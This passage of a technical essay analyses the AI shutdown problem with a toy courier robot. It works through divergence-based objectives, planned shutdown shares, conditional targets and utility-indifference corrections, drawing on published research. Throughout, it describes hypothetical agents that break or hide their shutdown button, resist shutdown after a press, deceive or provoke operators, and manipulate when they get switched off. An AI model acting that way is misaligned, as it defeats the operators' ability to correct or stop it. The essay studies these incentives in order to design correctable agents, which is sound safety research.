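Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the midpoint M of P and Q and averages D(P‖M) and D(Q‖M), both of which are finite because M is positive wherever P or Q is. (Sason and Verdú use the sum instead of the average, and their total variation also lacks the factor of one half.)

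The direct penalty f′(∞) is not the full penalty for shutdown. Sason and Verdú note that adding b·(t − 1) to f, for any constant b, raises f′(∞) by b but leaves the divergence unchanged. This is possible because probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the robot gives to shutdown has to come from the outcomes on the target's list. Under D(Q‖P), for example, shutdown has no direct penalty, but Leave still scores 0.051 because it delivers on 85% of errands rather than the target 90%.

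With the original target, (0.9, 0.1, 0), the three alternatives give these scores:

| | Leave | Disable | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| D(Q‖P) | 0.051 | 0.37 | 0.011 |

Leave ranks above Disable under all three, so the robot no longer ruins its deliveries to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of shutdown. But Block ties with Leave under total variation and beats it under the other two.

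Every f-divergence is zero when P equals Q, and Sason and Verdú show that it is never negative. If the robot broke the button and still delivered on exactly 90% of errands, it would match the target perfectly and get the best possible score under any f-divergence. Hafner and colleagues note that different divergences can lead to different solutions if the agent cannot reach the target. Changing the divergence changes the penalty for each kind of mismatch, but the target still gives shutdown zero probability.

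The designer also loses the ability to mark some outcomes as far worse than others. Suppose a policy already delivers less often and fails more often than the target distribution specifies. Turning another 1% of its errands from deliveries into failed deliveries increases the total variation distance by 0.01. Turning them into collisions with pedestrians, to which the target gives zero probability, increases it by the same amount. The KL divergence of the policy from the target stays finite in the first case but is infinite in the second. Sason and Verdú point out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence is arbitrarily large. This sensitivity is useful when the designer intends the zero as a prohibition, but it is a defect if the zero is an oversight.

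Before relying on a finite f′(∞), a designer should check which definition the software uses. *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) describes the traditional definition, which sets every f-divergence to infinity if P gives any probability to an outcome outside the support of Q. A program that uses this definition gives Leave an infinite score even under total variation.

### Swapping the two distributions

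D(Q‖P) behaves quite differently once shutdown is in the target. (Names are a poor guide to which version a program uses. Hafner and colleagues call D(P‖Q) the "reverse" KL, though it is the standard objective for these agents. It is safer to check which distribution the average is over.)

Suppose the designer uses D(Q‖P) and gives shutdown a target probability of 0.001. Shutdown then contributes 0.001·ln(0.001/s), which goes to infinity as s goes to zero. If Disable really makes shutdown impossible, its divergence is infinite, and the robot avoids it no matter how many deliveries it loses as a result. This seems to give the designer the intended protection against the robot making shutdown impossible.

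The protection is very weak because a logarithm grows slowly. Under Hide, the policy of stacking pallets until people reach the button on only 0.001% of errands, the shutdown term is 0.001·ln(100), or 0.005 nats. Even if the robot cut the chance of shutdown to one in a trillion, the term would be only 0.02 nats. If the pallets don't affect how the other errands turn out, Hide's total score is 0.004, against 0.046 for Leave, so the robot stacks the pallets.

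If the robot thinks that a broken button might still work once in a million errands, Disable is no longer forbidden either. Its score falls from infinity to 0.37, which is still worse than Leave, but only because Disable loses so many deliveries. A robot that follows Cromwell's rule never treats shutdown as impossible, so it never faces an infinite score.

D(Q‖P) is infinite whenever P gives zero probability to an outcome that the target Q gives positive probability, even if that outcome is bad. A perfectly reliable robot, with P = (1, 0, 0), would score infinity even under the original target, because that target gives "undelivered" a probability of 0.1. Under D(P‖Q), the same robot scores 0.105 nats.

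A further problem appears if the target covers whole histories of states and actions, as it does in fully probabilistic design. The logarithm of a history's probability under P is a sum of terms for how the world responds and terms for how the policy chooses actions. D(Q‖P) averages these terms over histories drawn from Q, and the agent can change only the terms for its own choices. The agent therefore minimizes the divergence by copying the target's action probabilities in every situation that occurs under Q, whatever those actions lead to in the real world.

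An agent like this has no reason to tamper with its shutdown button unless the target's own action rule includes tampering. But it doesn't plan, and the objective doesn't constrain its behaviour in situations that never occur under Q. If no operator reaches for the button in the target's histories, the objective allows any response when one does.

### Tsallis divergences

*Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design* replaces the KL divergence in fully probabilistic design with a family that has an adjustable parameter, r. The Tsallis divergence is the average over P of a modified logarithm of P/Q:

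log_r(v) = (v^(r−1) − 1)/(r − 1), for r > 0

As r approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary logarithm and the divergence becomes D(P‖Q). The paper uses this divergence for its flexibility, particularly for systems where extreme events are unusually common, and does not discuss shutdown.

If an outcome has zero target probability, v is infinite. With r below 1, v^(r−1) is then zero and the modified logarithm equals 1/(1 − r), so the outcome has a finite direct cost. With r at 1 or above, the cost is infinite. The courier's original target gives the following scores:

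| r | Direct cost per unit of shutdown probability | Leave | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.051 | 0.211 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.451 | 0.441 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.95 | 0.50 |

The robot leaves the button alone if r is below about 0.897 and breaks it if r is higher. So a finite penalty for shutdown doesn't guarantee good behaviour here, and it doesn't with a floor either. Block would still have the best score at r = 0.5, at 0.006.

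The paper's verbal description is an unreliable guide to choosing r. It says the divergence is less sensitive to rare events when r is above 1 and more sensitive when r is below 1, but the formula gives the opposite for an outcome that the target omits. The paper also says that the Tsallis divergence, like KL, is finite only if P is zero wherever Q is, but under its formula this is true only when r is at least 1. That statement may follow the traditional convention for f-divergences.

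If an action's desired probability is zero, changing r does not help either, because the paper's formula for the policy still multiplies by that probability.

The main drawback of the Tsallis version is that it makes planning much harder. With KL, the agent can plan backward from the last step because the divergence of a whole history is a sum of contributions from its steps. For two independent steps with Tsallis divergences A and B, the total is A + B + (r − 1)·A·B. (The paper prints 1 − r in place of r − 1, which does not follow from its definition.) The product term makes the best choice at one step depend on how far the agent departs from the target at the others.

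The paper's workaround starts with a guess at the whole policy. It works backward through the steps, using the current guess wherever the product terms would prevent a direct solution, then mixes the result with that guess and repeats. Parts of the paper, including the introduction to the method, still state that this provably converges to the optimal policy, but a later remark retracts the claim as mistaken. Whether the procedure converges and whether an optimal policy exists are left open. If there are only a few policies, a designer can avoid the problem by computing each score directly, as in the table above.

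## Giving shutdown a planned share of the target

The designer can explicitly give shutdown a planned share of the target, q, equal to the rate at which they expect operators to press the button, instead of setting a floor so high that it amounts to asking for shutdowns. With q = 0.05 and the remaining probability split nine to one as before, the target becomes (0.855, 0.095, 0.05). If the pallets in Hide don't affect the other errands, the courier's policies then score as follows.

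| Policy | Press probability | D(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 5% | 0.0001 |
| Hide | 0.001% | 0.051 |
| Block | 0 | 0.064 |
| Disable | 0 | 0.56 |

Leave is the robot's best option, even compared with Hide and Block, which lose it few deliveries or none. But that is because operators happen to press the button on 5% of errands, the same rate as in the target. If they press it more or less often, the robot has a reason to change the rate.

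### The press probability the robot prefers

Write p for the press probability. Sorting the outcomes by whether operators press the button splits the divergence into four terms:

D(P‖Q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)) + p·V_S + (1−p)·V_C

V_S is the lowest divergence the robot can reach in the shutdown branch, given that operators press and it shuts down. V_C is the lowest it can reach in the continuation branch, given that they don't press and it continues. Each divergence compares the robot's predictions within a branch with the target's probabilities for that branch, rescaled to add up to one. The courier's list has only one shutdown outcome, so V_S is zero. V_C is zero if the robot delivers on exactly 90% of uninterrupted errands.

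When both branch costs are zero, only the first two terms remain. Their sum is zero at p = q and positive everywhere else, so the robot resists shutdown when p is above q and seeks it when p is below q. On a shift when operators would never press, the robot scores ln(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats, and it can lower this score by provoking them to press. To raise the press rate to 5%, it would accept a drop in its delivery rate on the other errands from 90% to about 79%.

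When the branch costs differ, the robot prefers to spend more time in the cheaper branch. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln( p/(1−p) ) = ln( q/(1−q) ) + V_C − V_S

and solving for p gives the preferred press probability:

p* = q·e^(−V_S) / ( q·e^(−V_S) + (1−q)·e^(−V_C) )

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* derives a formula of the same form. In that paper, an agent's probability for each action is a default probability times the exponential of the action's value, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here, q is the default probability and the branch cost counts as negative value.

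For q = 0.05, V_S = 0 and V_C = 0.3, the preferred probability is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95·0.741), or 6.6%. This probability rises quickly as the robot's prospects get worse. The last row of the next table adds a collision outcome. The target gives this outcome a probability of one in a million on errands without a press.

| What the robot expects if nobody presses | V_C | Preferred press probability |
|---|---|---|
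| Delivers on 90% of errands | 0 | 5% |
| Delivers on about 61% | 0.3 | 6.6% |
| Never delivers | 2.3 | 34% |
| Has an even chance of hitting a pedestrian | 6.2 | 96% |

When shutdown has a planned share of the target, a deliberate zero elsewhere in the target can make the robot seek its own shutdown. Suppose the target gives collisions zero probability, and the robot can't completely rule them out while it is running but considers itself harmless once it is off. V_C is then infinite and the preferred press probability is 1, so the robot will try to make certain that someone switches it off, however small the risk of a collision.

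The designer should also define shutdown carefully. If the outcome is listed only as "shut down", a robot that drives into a canal fills the share as well as one that its operators stop. The designer can instead list "operators stopped the robot" and "the robot stopped in some other way" separately, and give the share only to the first. Large AI systems need finer distinctions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) suggests counting an agent as safely off only if it shut down without creating remote subagents, though it concedes that this may be hard to measure.

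### The tolerance range

The main advantage of a planned share is that the incentive to interfere nearly vanishes when the press probability is close to q. With equal branch costs, the divergence there is approximately

(p − q)² / ( 2q(1−q) )

Because the difference is squared, small departures from q add little to the divergence. Suppose any interference would lose the robot 0.01 nats through missed deliveries. The robot then won't interfere if the press probability is between roughly 2% and 8% (2.2% and 8.4% using the exact divergence), even if interfering could bring it to exactly 5%. With a floor of 10^−3 instead of a planned share, the robot could gain about 0.15 nats by preventing presses without losing deliveries.

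The range is centred on the preferred probability, so it changes with the branch costs. At V_C = 0.3, it runs from roughly 3% to 10%.

This tolerance is unusual among agents with consistent preferences. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) lists a few conditions on an agent's preferences that look harmless, and proves that an agent satisfying them will in many cases interfere with its button, either to get it pressed or to keep people from pressing it, and will accept a loss in order to do this. One of his conditions, monotonicity, requires that an agent that likes one prospect at least as much as another must also like a higher chance of the first at least as much as a lower chance. The courier violates monotonicity because its divergence from the target is 0.05 nats when continuation is certain and 3.0 nats when shutdown is certain, but lowest when the chance of shutdown is 5%.

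The tolerance therefore depends on the entropy term. The evidence objective, which omits it, satisfies monotonicity. Under that objective, every shutdown counts against the robot, whatever the current press rate, and a robot that can easily prevent presses will prevent them all. A designer who gives shutdown a planned share of the target has to make sure the software minimises the full divergence.

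### When operators find a fault

Suppose the operators discover a crack in the robot's frame that its own sensors can't detect. They will press the button with probability 0.9, and the robot can predict this. Leave now scores

0.9·ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.95) ≈ 2.60 − 0.23 ≈ 2.4 nats

Disable still scores 0.56, so the robot breaks the button. It would break the button even if the errand were then certain to fail, because certain failure scores ln(1/0.095), or 2.35 nats. The robot's incentive to resist grows as the press probability rises above q, so the incentive is strongest when the operators most need to stop the robot.

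The problem can arise even when q is estimated correctly. Suppose that a fault appears on one errand in twenty, and that operators always press the button on that errand and never on the others, so the average press rate is exactly 5%. If the robot can't tell which errand will have the fault, it predicts a 5% chance every time and leaves the button alone. If it can, it scores the faulty errand at 3.0 nats and the others at 0.05. The better it predicts the operators, the more reason it has to prevent the one press they want and to provoke presses that nobody needs.

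A robot that scores its policy once, over all the errands together, avoids this incentive, but that score depends only on the overall shutdown rate. If the robot prevents the press on the faulty errand and provokes one on another errand, the rate is still 5%, so the score doesn't favor the right shutdown over the wrong one.

Raising q makes the robot accept more presses when there is a fault, but also makes it seek them when there isn't. Leave beats Disable on the faulty errand only if q is at least about 28%. At q = 0.3, Leave scores 0.79 and Disable scores 0.87. But on an ordinary errand with a 5% press probability, the robot could then gain up to 0.20 nats by getting itself switched off more often.

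The robot accepts the press if it sees the same danger as the operators. If its brakes fail and it expects an even chance of hitting a pedestrian, its preferred press probability is 0.96, so a probability of 0.9 is close to what it prefers. The robot resists when the operators know about a fault that it doesn't, or when it doesn't consider the fault harmful. People most need a shutdown button for these faults, since a robot that recognised the danger could stop by itself.

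### When the robot replans after a press

So far the courier has always stopped when someone pressed a working button. Consider a version that has to carry out its own shutdown, and that makes a new plan after the press using the same target. Only two simple options are left:

Comply: P = (0, 0, 1), which scores ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats

Resist: P = (0.9, 0.1, 0), which scores ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05 nats

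The robot keeps working after the press, or, if it can randomise, its best plan is to obey one press in twenty. Before the press, 5% was a forecast of how often operators would stop the robot, but afterwards it becomes the rate at which the robot should obey them. Complying beats working normally only if q, shutdown's share of the target, is above one half, and a robot with that target would try to be off on most of its errands.

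Active inference agents are exposed to this failure because they replan repeatedly. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains that the designer generally has to specify such an agent's preferences in advance, and that these can stay the same at every step or change over time. Changing them on a schedule doesn't help, because the designer can't know in advance when somebody will press the button. The target has to depend on whether the button has been pressed, and a single planned share doesn't.

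Replanning can also cause too many shutdowns. Suppose the robot can switch itself off, looks only one step ahead, and has a 5% target for being off at the next step. If it replans and meets that target at every step, the probability that it switches itself off within 20 steps is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, although the designer may have meant 5% for the whole errand.

### Training agents towards equal shares

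Researchers have come closest to training a planned share with a different approach. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid with a button that delays shutdown. The agents play the same grid many times, and the reward for a coin shrinks if they have often chosen that run length before. Since the agents can't tell one attempt from another, they can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Their best policy is to choose each available run length with equal probability and collect as many coins as possible within it.

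The researchers measure this randomness by the entropy of the run lengths, in bits. With two lengths available, the divergence from an even split is one bit minus that entropy, so a perfect score means matching a planned share of one half.

Thornley and colleagues don't want a deployed agent to enforce that share, though. In deployment the time of shutdown is uncertain, and they want an agent that never gives anything up to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. But a divergence minimiser with an even target would give up as much as 0.046 nats to lower the chance of early shutdown from 65% to 50%. They argue that random choice between lengths in training, together with other plausible conditions, leads to agents that don't make such trades.

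Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents: Generalizing stochastic choice in RL agents and LLMs*, tested whether this happens in four language models, the largest being gpt-oss-20b. On new tasks, the entropy of the trained models' choices between two shutdown times was between 0.65 and 0.88 bits, compared with between 0.03 and 0.23 bits for the untrained models. A 24–76 split has an entropy of about 0.8 bits. The trained models still almost always chose the better piece of work at each length.

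The researchers then offered the models ways to influence shutdown that took points off the score for their work. In one example, writing a "runtime-management script" cuts the chance of early shutdown from 65% to 25%. The script lowers the score by two points whether shutdown comes early or late, but the expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5 because a later shutdown allows better work. The share of answers in which the models chose to influence shutdown this way was 5 to 20 percentage points lower after the new training than after ordinary fine-tuning, and 17 to 27 percentage points lower when there was little to gain.

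These figures come from a rerun published in October 2026, after the researchers found that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results. A fall of 5 points in answers to hypothetical questions is modest evidence that models can learn to randomise between shutdown times without learning to defend a quota.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this neutrality makes an agent give up a lot. If pressing the delay button gives an agent time to collect far more coins, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time, however many coins it forgoes. The researchers' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. A planned share has a similar drawback. Even if no operator had any reason to switch the courier off, it would do best by being switched off on 5% of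 its errands, however valuable the parcels were.

### Is it bad for an agent to seek shutdown?

Both failures go away if q is close to 1. Suppose q is 0.99 and the rest of the target keeps its nine-to-one split. After a press, complying scores 0.01 nats and continuing to work scores 4.6. A robot that expects a press with 90% probability has no reason to resist, because a higher probability would be closer to the target. If the robot has no way to get switched off, it scores ln(1/0.01) + V_C. The first term is constant, so the robot does its delivery work as well as it can.

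Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose agents of roughly this kind, though not in terms of KL divergence. Their AI has shutdown as its only final goal, and its designers put barriers in the way. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that the AI can open only by cracking cryptographic codes, and offer it access in exchange for completing tasks. An AI that can't hack has to complete the tasks, but one that learns to hack opens the safe and switches itself off, so the button also serves as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

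They also argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and easier to finish. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded, while an AI told to make a thousand paperclips may keep recounting them because it can never be completely sure that it made a thousand.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, enclosures that limit what the AI can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button is just outside it. Any worrying ability should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, to catch an AI that gains free access to the internet, the designers could make the inner sandbox open as soon as anyone visits a particular website. The AI also has a secondary goal of doing useful work while it can't get out.

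The barriers are essential because, with q = 0.99 and an accessible operator, the courier would abandon every parcel to get itself switched off. Thornley and colleagues object that a shutdown-seeking AI might behave badly on purpose to get shut down, or do serious harm to ensure that nobody could ever turn it back on.

Goldstein and Robinson treat this kind of bad behaviour as a sign of badly designed barriers. If an AI meant to draw cute animals starts drawing disturbing ones, its operators can switch it off, adjust the design and try again. They might also use a "slow shutdown", which reduces the AI's computing power until it can do almost nothing, so that misbehaving becomes a poor way to reach its goal. This reply is convincing for disturbing pictures but weaker for a robot that might drive at people, because the designers learn about the bad barrier only after someone has been in danger.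 Goldstein and Robinson also acknowledge that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from permanently disabling it while it was off.

Conitzer is more cautious about the whole approach. An AI able to shut itself down might delay while it made the world more favourable to its plan, or waste effort looking for a way out instead of working. He thinks designers could arrange things so that the AI soon benefits from giving up. People might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, until the AI was too capable to contain. His informal proof that the method prevents dangerous AI assumes that designers anticipate every dangerous ability and that people stop building stronger systems after the first shutdown, and he calls these assumptions "rather strong".

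Most definitions of the shutdown problem still require that the agent not cause its shutdown button to be pressed. Thornley's definition does, as do those in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025). Thorstad drops this requirement because he doesn't assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

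That seems right for the courier with failed brakes, which ought to attract the operators' attention. It doesn't excuse the courier on a quiet shift, which provokes operators only because the press rate has fallen below 5%. Whether the agent should seek shutdown depends on its reason. In the formula for the preferred probability, V_C can provide a good reason because it rises when continuing would be harmful. But V_C also rises when the robot is merely bad at its job, and q gives the agent a reason to seek shutdowns even when V_C is zero.

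Thorstad also argues that a shutdown request should make an agent more confident that continuing would end badly, because people rarely ask without a reason. An agent that expects a catastrophe may prefer to be off. In the courier example, this evidence would have to be strong. In the replanning case with q = 0.05, complying beats resisting only if V_C is above ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9 nats. If the target gives a collision a one-in-a-million chance, the robot would have to conclude from the request that carrying on meant roughly a 25% chance of hitting someone. Operators may well want to stop it over a 1% chance, which raises V_C by only 0.08 nats.

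## Making the target depend on the operators' decision

The courier with a 5% share for shutdown goes back to work after a press because its target uses one number as both a forecast of how often operators will press the button and a rule for how often to obey them. The designer can separate the two by giving each combination of button state and outcome its own target probability, so that "pressed and off" is listed separately from "pressed and still running".

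### Obedience as a conditional probability

To write this target, the designer chooses the probability q of a press, the probabilities of what should happen after a press, and the probabilities of what should happen without one. Suppose q = 0.05, "off" is certain after a press, and the usual nine-to-one split applies otherwise. The target is then as follows.

| Outcome | Target probability |
|---|---|
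| Pressed, off | 0.05 |
| Pressed, still running | 0 |
| Not pressed, delivered | 0.855 |
| Not pressed, undelivered | 0.095 |

Each probability is the chance of the button's state times the chance of the outcome given that state. The divergence has the same four terms as for a planned share. The logarithm turns each product into a sum, so the terms separate into two parts, which is the chain rule for KL divergence.

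The first part is the press term, p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)), which compares the press probability p with q. The second part, p·V_S + (1−p)·V_C, is the expected divergence within the two branches. With a planned share, V_S was always zero because the shutdown branch contained only one outcome. V_S now measures how far the robot's behaviour after a press departs from the target for that branch.

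Suppose the robot makes a new plan just after operators press the button. Then p is 1 and the press term is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, whatever the robot does next. The robot can change only V_S, which is zero if it shuts down and infinite if it leaves any chance of carrying on. Shutting down is therefore the best plan for every positive q, whereas with a single planned share it was best only for q above one half.

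### A switch that sometimes fails

Real switches sometimes fail, so suppose the courier's fails once in every 1,000 presses, through no fault of the robot. Under Leave, operators press on 5% of errands, so "pressed, still running" happens on one errand in 20,000. The designer gave that outcome a target probability of zero to demand perfect obedience, so Leave scores infinity, as does every other policy that allows a press, however obedient the robot is. Disable makes a press impossible and scores 0.56. The robot therefore has an unlimited incentive to prevent presses, and it breaks the button.

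The fix is to set the target probability of "still running", given a press, to the real failure rate of 0.001. An obedient robot with this switch then matches the target exactly, so V_S is zero and Leave scores 0.0001 again. A robot that resists after a press makes "still running" certain, which adds ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats. Resisting gains it nothing, because deliveries made after a press don't count towards the target.

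The designer doesn't need to know the failure rate precisely. If the switch really fails on 1% of presses, each press adds only 0.014 nats. If it has worn out and fails half the time, each press adds 2.8 nats, which gives the robot a reason to act. Repairing the switch would be best. If the robot can't repair it, Hide, the policy of stacking pallets in front of the button, beats Leave once the failure rate passes about 22%. A larger allowance for failure raises that threshold but also reduces the penalty for resisting, which is 4.6 nats at an allowance of 0.01.

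A zero in the other branch causes the opposite problem. A courier robot with a flat battery is off even though nobody pressed the button. The table above counts this as "undelivered", which does no harm. But if the designer had listed "not pressed, off" separately and given it zero probability, the robot would try to get the button pressed on every errand, as it does when the target rules out collisions.

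The definitions of "pressed" and "off" also matter. If "pressed" means that a signal reached the robot's computer, a robot that cuts the wire has prevented a press. If it means that a person pushed the button, the same robot is still running after a press and incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats. *Human Control* (2023) models shutdown with separate variables for the human's instruction, the AI's decision to obey and the shutdown itself. The AI counts as shut down only if any subagents have stopped too.

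### Before the press

The conditional target doesn't help if the robot makes sure nobody can press. In the earlier cracked-frame example, where operators will press with probability 0.9, Leave still scores 2.4 and Disable 0.56. Nearly all of the 2.4 comes from the press term.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad relies on a similar distinction between what an agent prefers and what it prefers given a request. When his dog finds something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but prefers to drop it once he asks. Thorstad argues that an agent's reluctance to shut down unprompted is little evidence of what it will do when asked. This is fair, and the conditional target gives the courier preferences of this kind. But a dog with both preferences also has a reason to stay out of earshot when it finds something to eat. Thorstad expects an agent that cares about people's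 wishes to also dislike evading their orders. The courier's target includes no such concern, so the designer has to deal with the press term another way.

The simplest option is to delete the target. The robot then minimises p·V_S + (1−p)·V_C, which has no penalty for operators pressing the button more or less often than a set frequency. In the cracked-frame case, Leave scores almost zero and Disable scores 0.51, so the robot chooses Leave.

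Unfortunately, the remaining score is linear in p, so the robot moves the press probability as far as it can towards the branch with the lower score. With a reliable switch, that is nearly always the shutdown branch, because turning off perfectly is easier than delivering parcels perfectly. The robot would get its best possible score by having someone switch it off on every errand. Goldstein and Robinson deliberately propose agents of this kind. If the switch is slightly less reliable than its target and deliveries are going well, the preference reverses. With a 1% failure rate, Leave scores 0.0008 and Hide scores 0.0002, so the robot chooses Hide and stacks the pallets.

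### Why equal branch costs are a knife edge

If V_S and V_C were equal, this score would not depend on the press probability. A designer might try to make them equal by adding a fixed penalty to the shutdown branch.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied the same idea with utilities, where higher is better. Their agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed a button, and acts again. Its normal utility function, U_N, applies unless they press the button, in which case a shutdown utility function, U_S, gives it a fixed utility for shutting down. They prove that if this fixed utility is low enough, the agent will accept a loss in U_N to make a press less likely, for example by deceiving the programmers. If it is high enough, the agent will accept a loss to make a press more likely, and might deliberately do harm to alarm them. Both incentives disappear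 when the fixed utility equals the utility available from carrying on. If manipulating the programmers would lose the agent a lot of utility, a nearby value may be good enough.

A simulation in Holtman (2020), *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows how narrow the range of rewards that prevents manipulation is when the agent gives up little to manipulate. An agent runs a car factory in a town where people will eventually press a button to stop petrol-car production. A petrol car earns the agent 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, while an electric car earns 1 at any time. The agent can also lobby the townspeople to press earlier or later, but it then builds nine cars instead of ten in that time step. With these rewards, it lobbies for delay. Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars built after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a later press, at 2.0 it left the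 townspeople alone, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

Thornley's theorems explain why this balance is so fragile. The first concerns an agent that can lower, maintain or raise the chance of the shutdown button being pressed, with no other effect. The theorem assumes six conditions, including the monotonicity that a planned share violates. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers carrying on to shutdown will reliably lower the chance and one that prefers shutdown will raise it, so only an agent with no preference between the two is safe.

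Thornley's second theorem shows that such a lack of preference is rare in an agent that can compare any two options and has transitive preferences. Such an agent lacks a preference between two options only when it ranks them exactly equal, so the slightest improvement to either one makes the agent prefer that option. In his example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life that ends in shutdown or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of a short life with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer within lives of the same length, it can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of those pairs.

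The courier without a press term is in this position. Its designer could set the shutdown penalty so that the branch costs match on a dry day, but rain raises V_C, and the robot then tries to get someone to switch it off.

By the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. In Thornley's example, an agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 now would give up the 50 to stay on for the 101. A KL agent that adds up its divergence over a whole errand without discounting later steps is very patient in this sense.

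### Corrections that the agent computes itself

A charge fixed in advance can't adjust to changes in the weather, but the agent can recompute it when the weather changes. Holtman credits this idea to Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). Armstrong discusses agents that learn their values from people and so have a reason to manipulate what they learn. He describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason.

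For the courier, the indifference correction is V_C − V_S, added to the cost of the shutdown branch and recalculated for each policy. The shutdown branch then costs V_S + (V_C − V_S) = V_C, the same as the other branch, so the whole score is V_C whatever the press probability. Soares and colleagues write the correction for utilities as

f(a) = E[ U_N given no press, after action a ] − E[ U_S given a press, after action a ]

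and add it to U_S. The first part compensates the agent for what it loses through a press, and the second takes away whatever it would gain from one.

Once the operators have pressed the button, the correction is a constant, so the robot still minimises V_S by shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove the equivalent for their agent. They also prove that the agent won't accept any loss in U_N, however small, just to change the chance of a press, and that until it sees that the button has been pressed, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes the button won't be pressed.

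Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of behaviour "effective disbelief". They distinguish it from two other aims of indifference methods: letting rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event, and switching an agent from one reward function to another as if it had not expected the change.

Thornley points out that his theorems don't apply to agents with such a correction, because these agents violate the condition that the ranking of two options must not depend on what else is available. Suppose the courier can only shut down or take a slow route. The correction makes the two equally good. If a fast route opens, the correction makes shutdown as good as the fast route, so the courier now ranks shutdown above the slow route, although neither has changed. This is harmless in a courier, though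 it looks odd as a theory of rational choice.

### What the correction fails to protect

The more serious objections concern what the robot does before a press. A corrected robot has no reason to keep its button working. If the switch wears out and fails half the time, V_S rises to 2.8 nats, but the correction falls by the same amount, so the score doesn't change. Without the correction, the worn switch would worsen the robot's score by 0.14 nats per errand at a 5% press rate. Hide also scores the same as Leave, so the robot would move the pallets in front of the button if that happened to clear a slightly quicker path to the loading bay.

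The LessWrong wiki entry *utility indifference* describes a version of the method whose offset contains the shutdown utility with its sign reversed. It reports that this version is now thought to be flawed because of the principle that one should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function.

The same gap appears when the agent builds other machines. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the agent's button, but it wouldn't if that took any extra work. However severely U_S penalizes machines that keep running, the correction offsets the penalty. Arbital's *Utility indifference* includes this in its statement of the problem, which requires an AI that wants to preserve both the button and its own response to it. The page calls the problem open.

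A further objection is that the agent can "manage the news". Soares and colleagues give an example in which an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Given no press, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. It builds the arm, even though pressing the button after tails can't change how the coin landed. By the same reasoning, an agent that expects people to shut it down after what it considers good news has a motive to change those people.

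The courier can do this too. Suppose that on a wet day it delivers only 70% of its parcels and nobody intends to press, so V_C is 0.154 nats. Suppose also that it can tell when an errand is going to fail, and can annoy the operators into pressing on about three-quarters of those errands. The errands without a press then have exactly nine deliveries for every failure, and V_C drops to zero, although it delivers no more parcels than before.

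Soares and colleagues suggest that reasoning about what would happen, instead of conditioning on what did, might solve this. One way is to have the robot plan as if the button had no effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) develops agents that choose their actions using a deliberately inaccurate model of the world. One plans as though the world ended a fixed number of steps ahead, although it will keep acting indefinitely. The courier's model would wrongly assume that errands continue normally after a press. In that model, a failing errand fails whether or not someone presses the button, so the robot gains nothing by annoying the operators. When someone does press it, a separate rule or the conditional target makes the robot shut down.

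The wet-day scores show how the treatments of the press term differ. The scores are for a working switch and, in treatments that use a share, a share of 5%.

| Treatment of the press term | No presses | Presses on a random half of errands | Presses on 22% of errands, all of them failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Dropped | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Indifference correction | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
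| Button assumed to have no effect | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The last row is the only one in which the robot has no reason to influence the presses. But that robot plans as if a press did nothing, so it takes no precautions against one. It will carry a load across a railway line without considering that someone might stop it halfway. It also has no more reason than the corrected robot to look after the button or to build machines that obey it.

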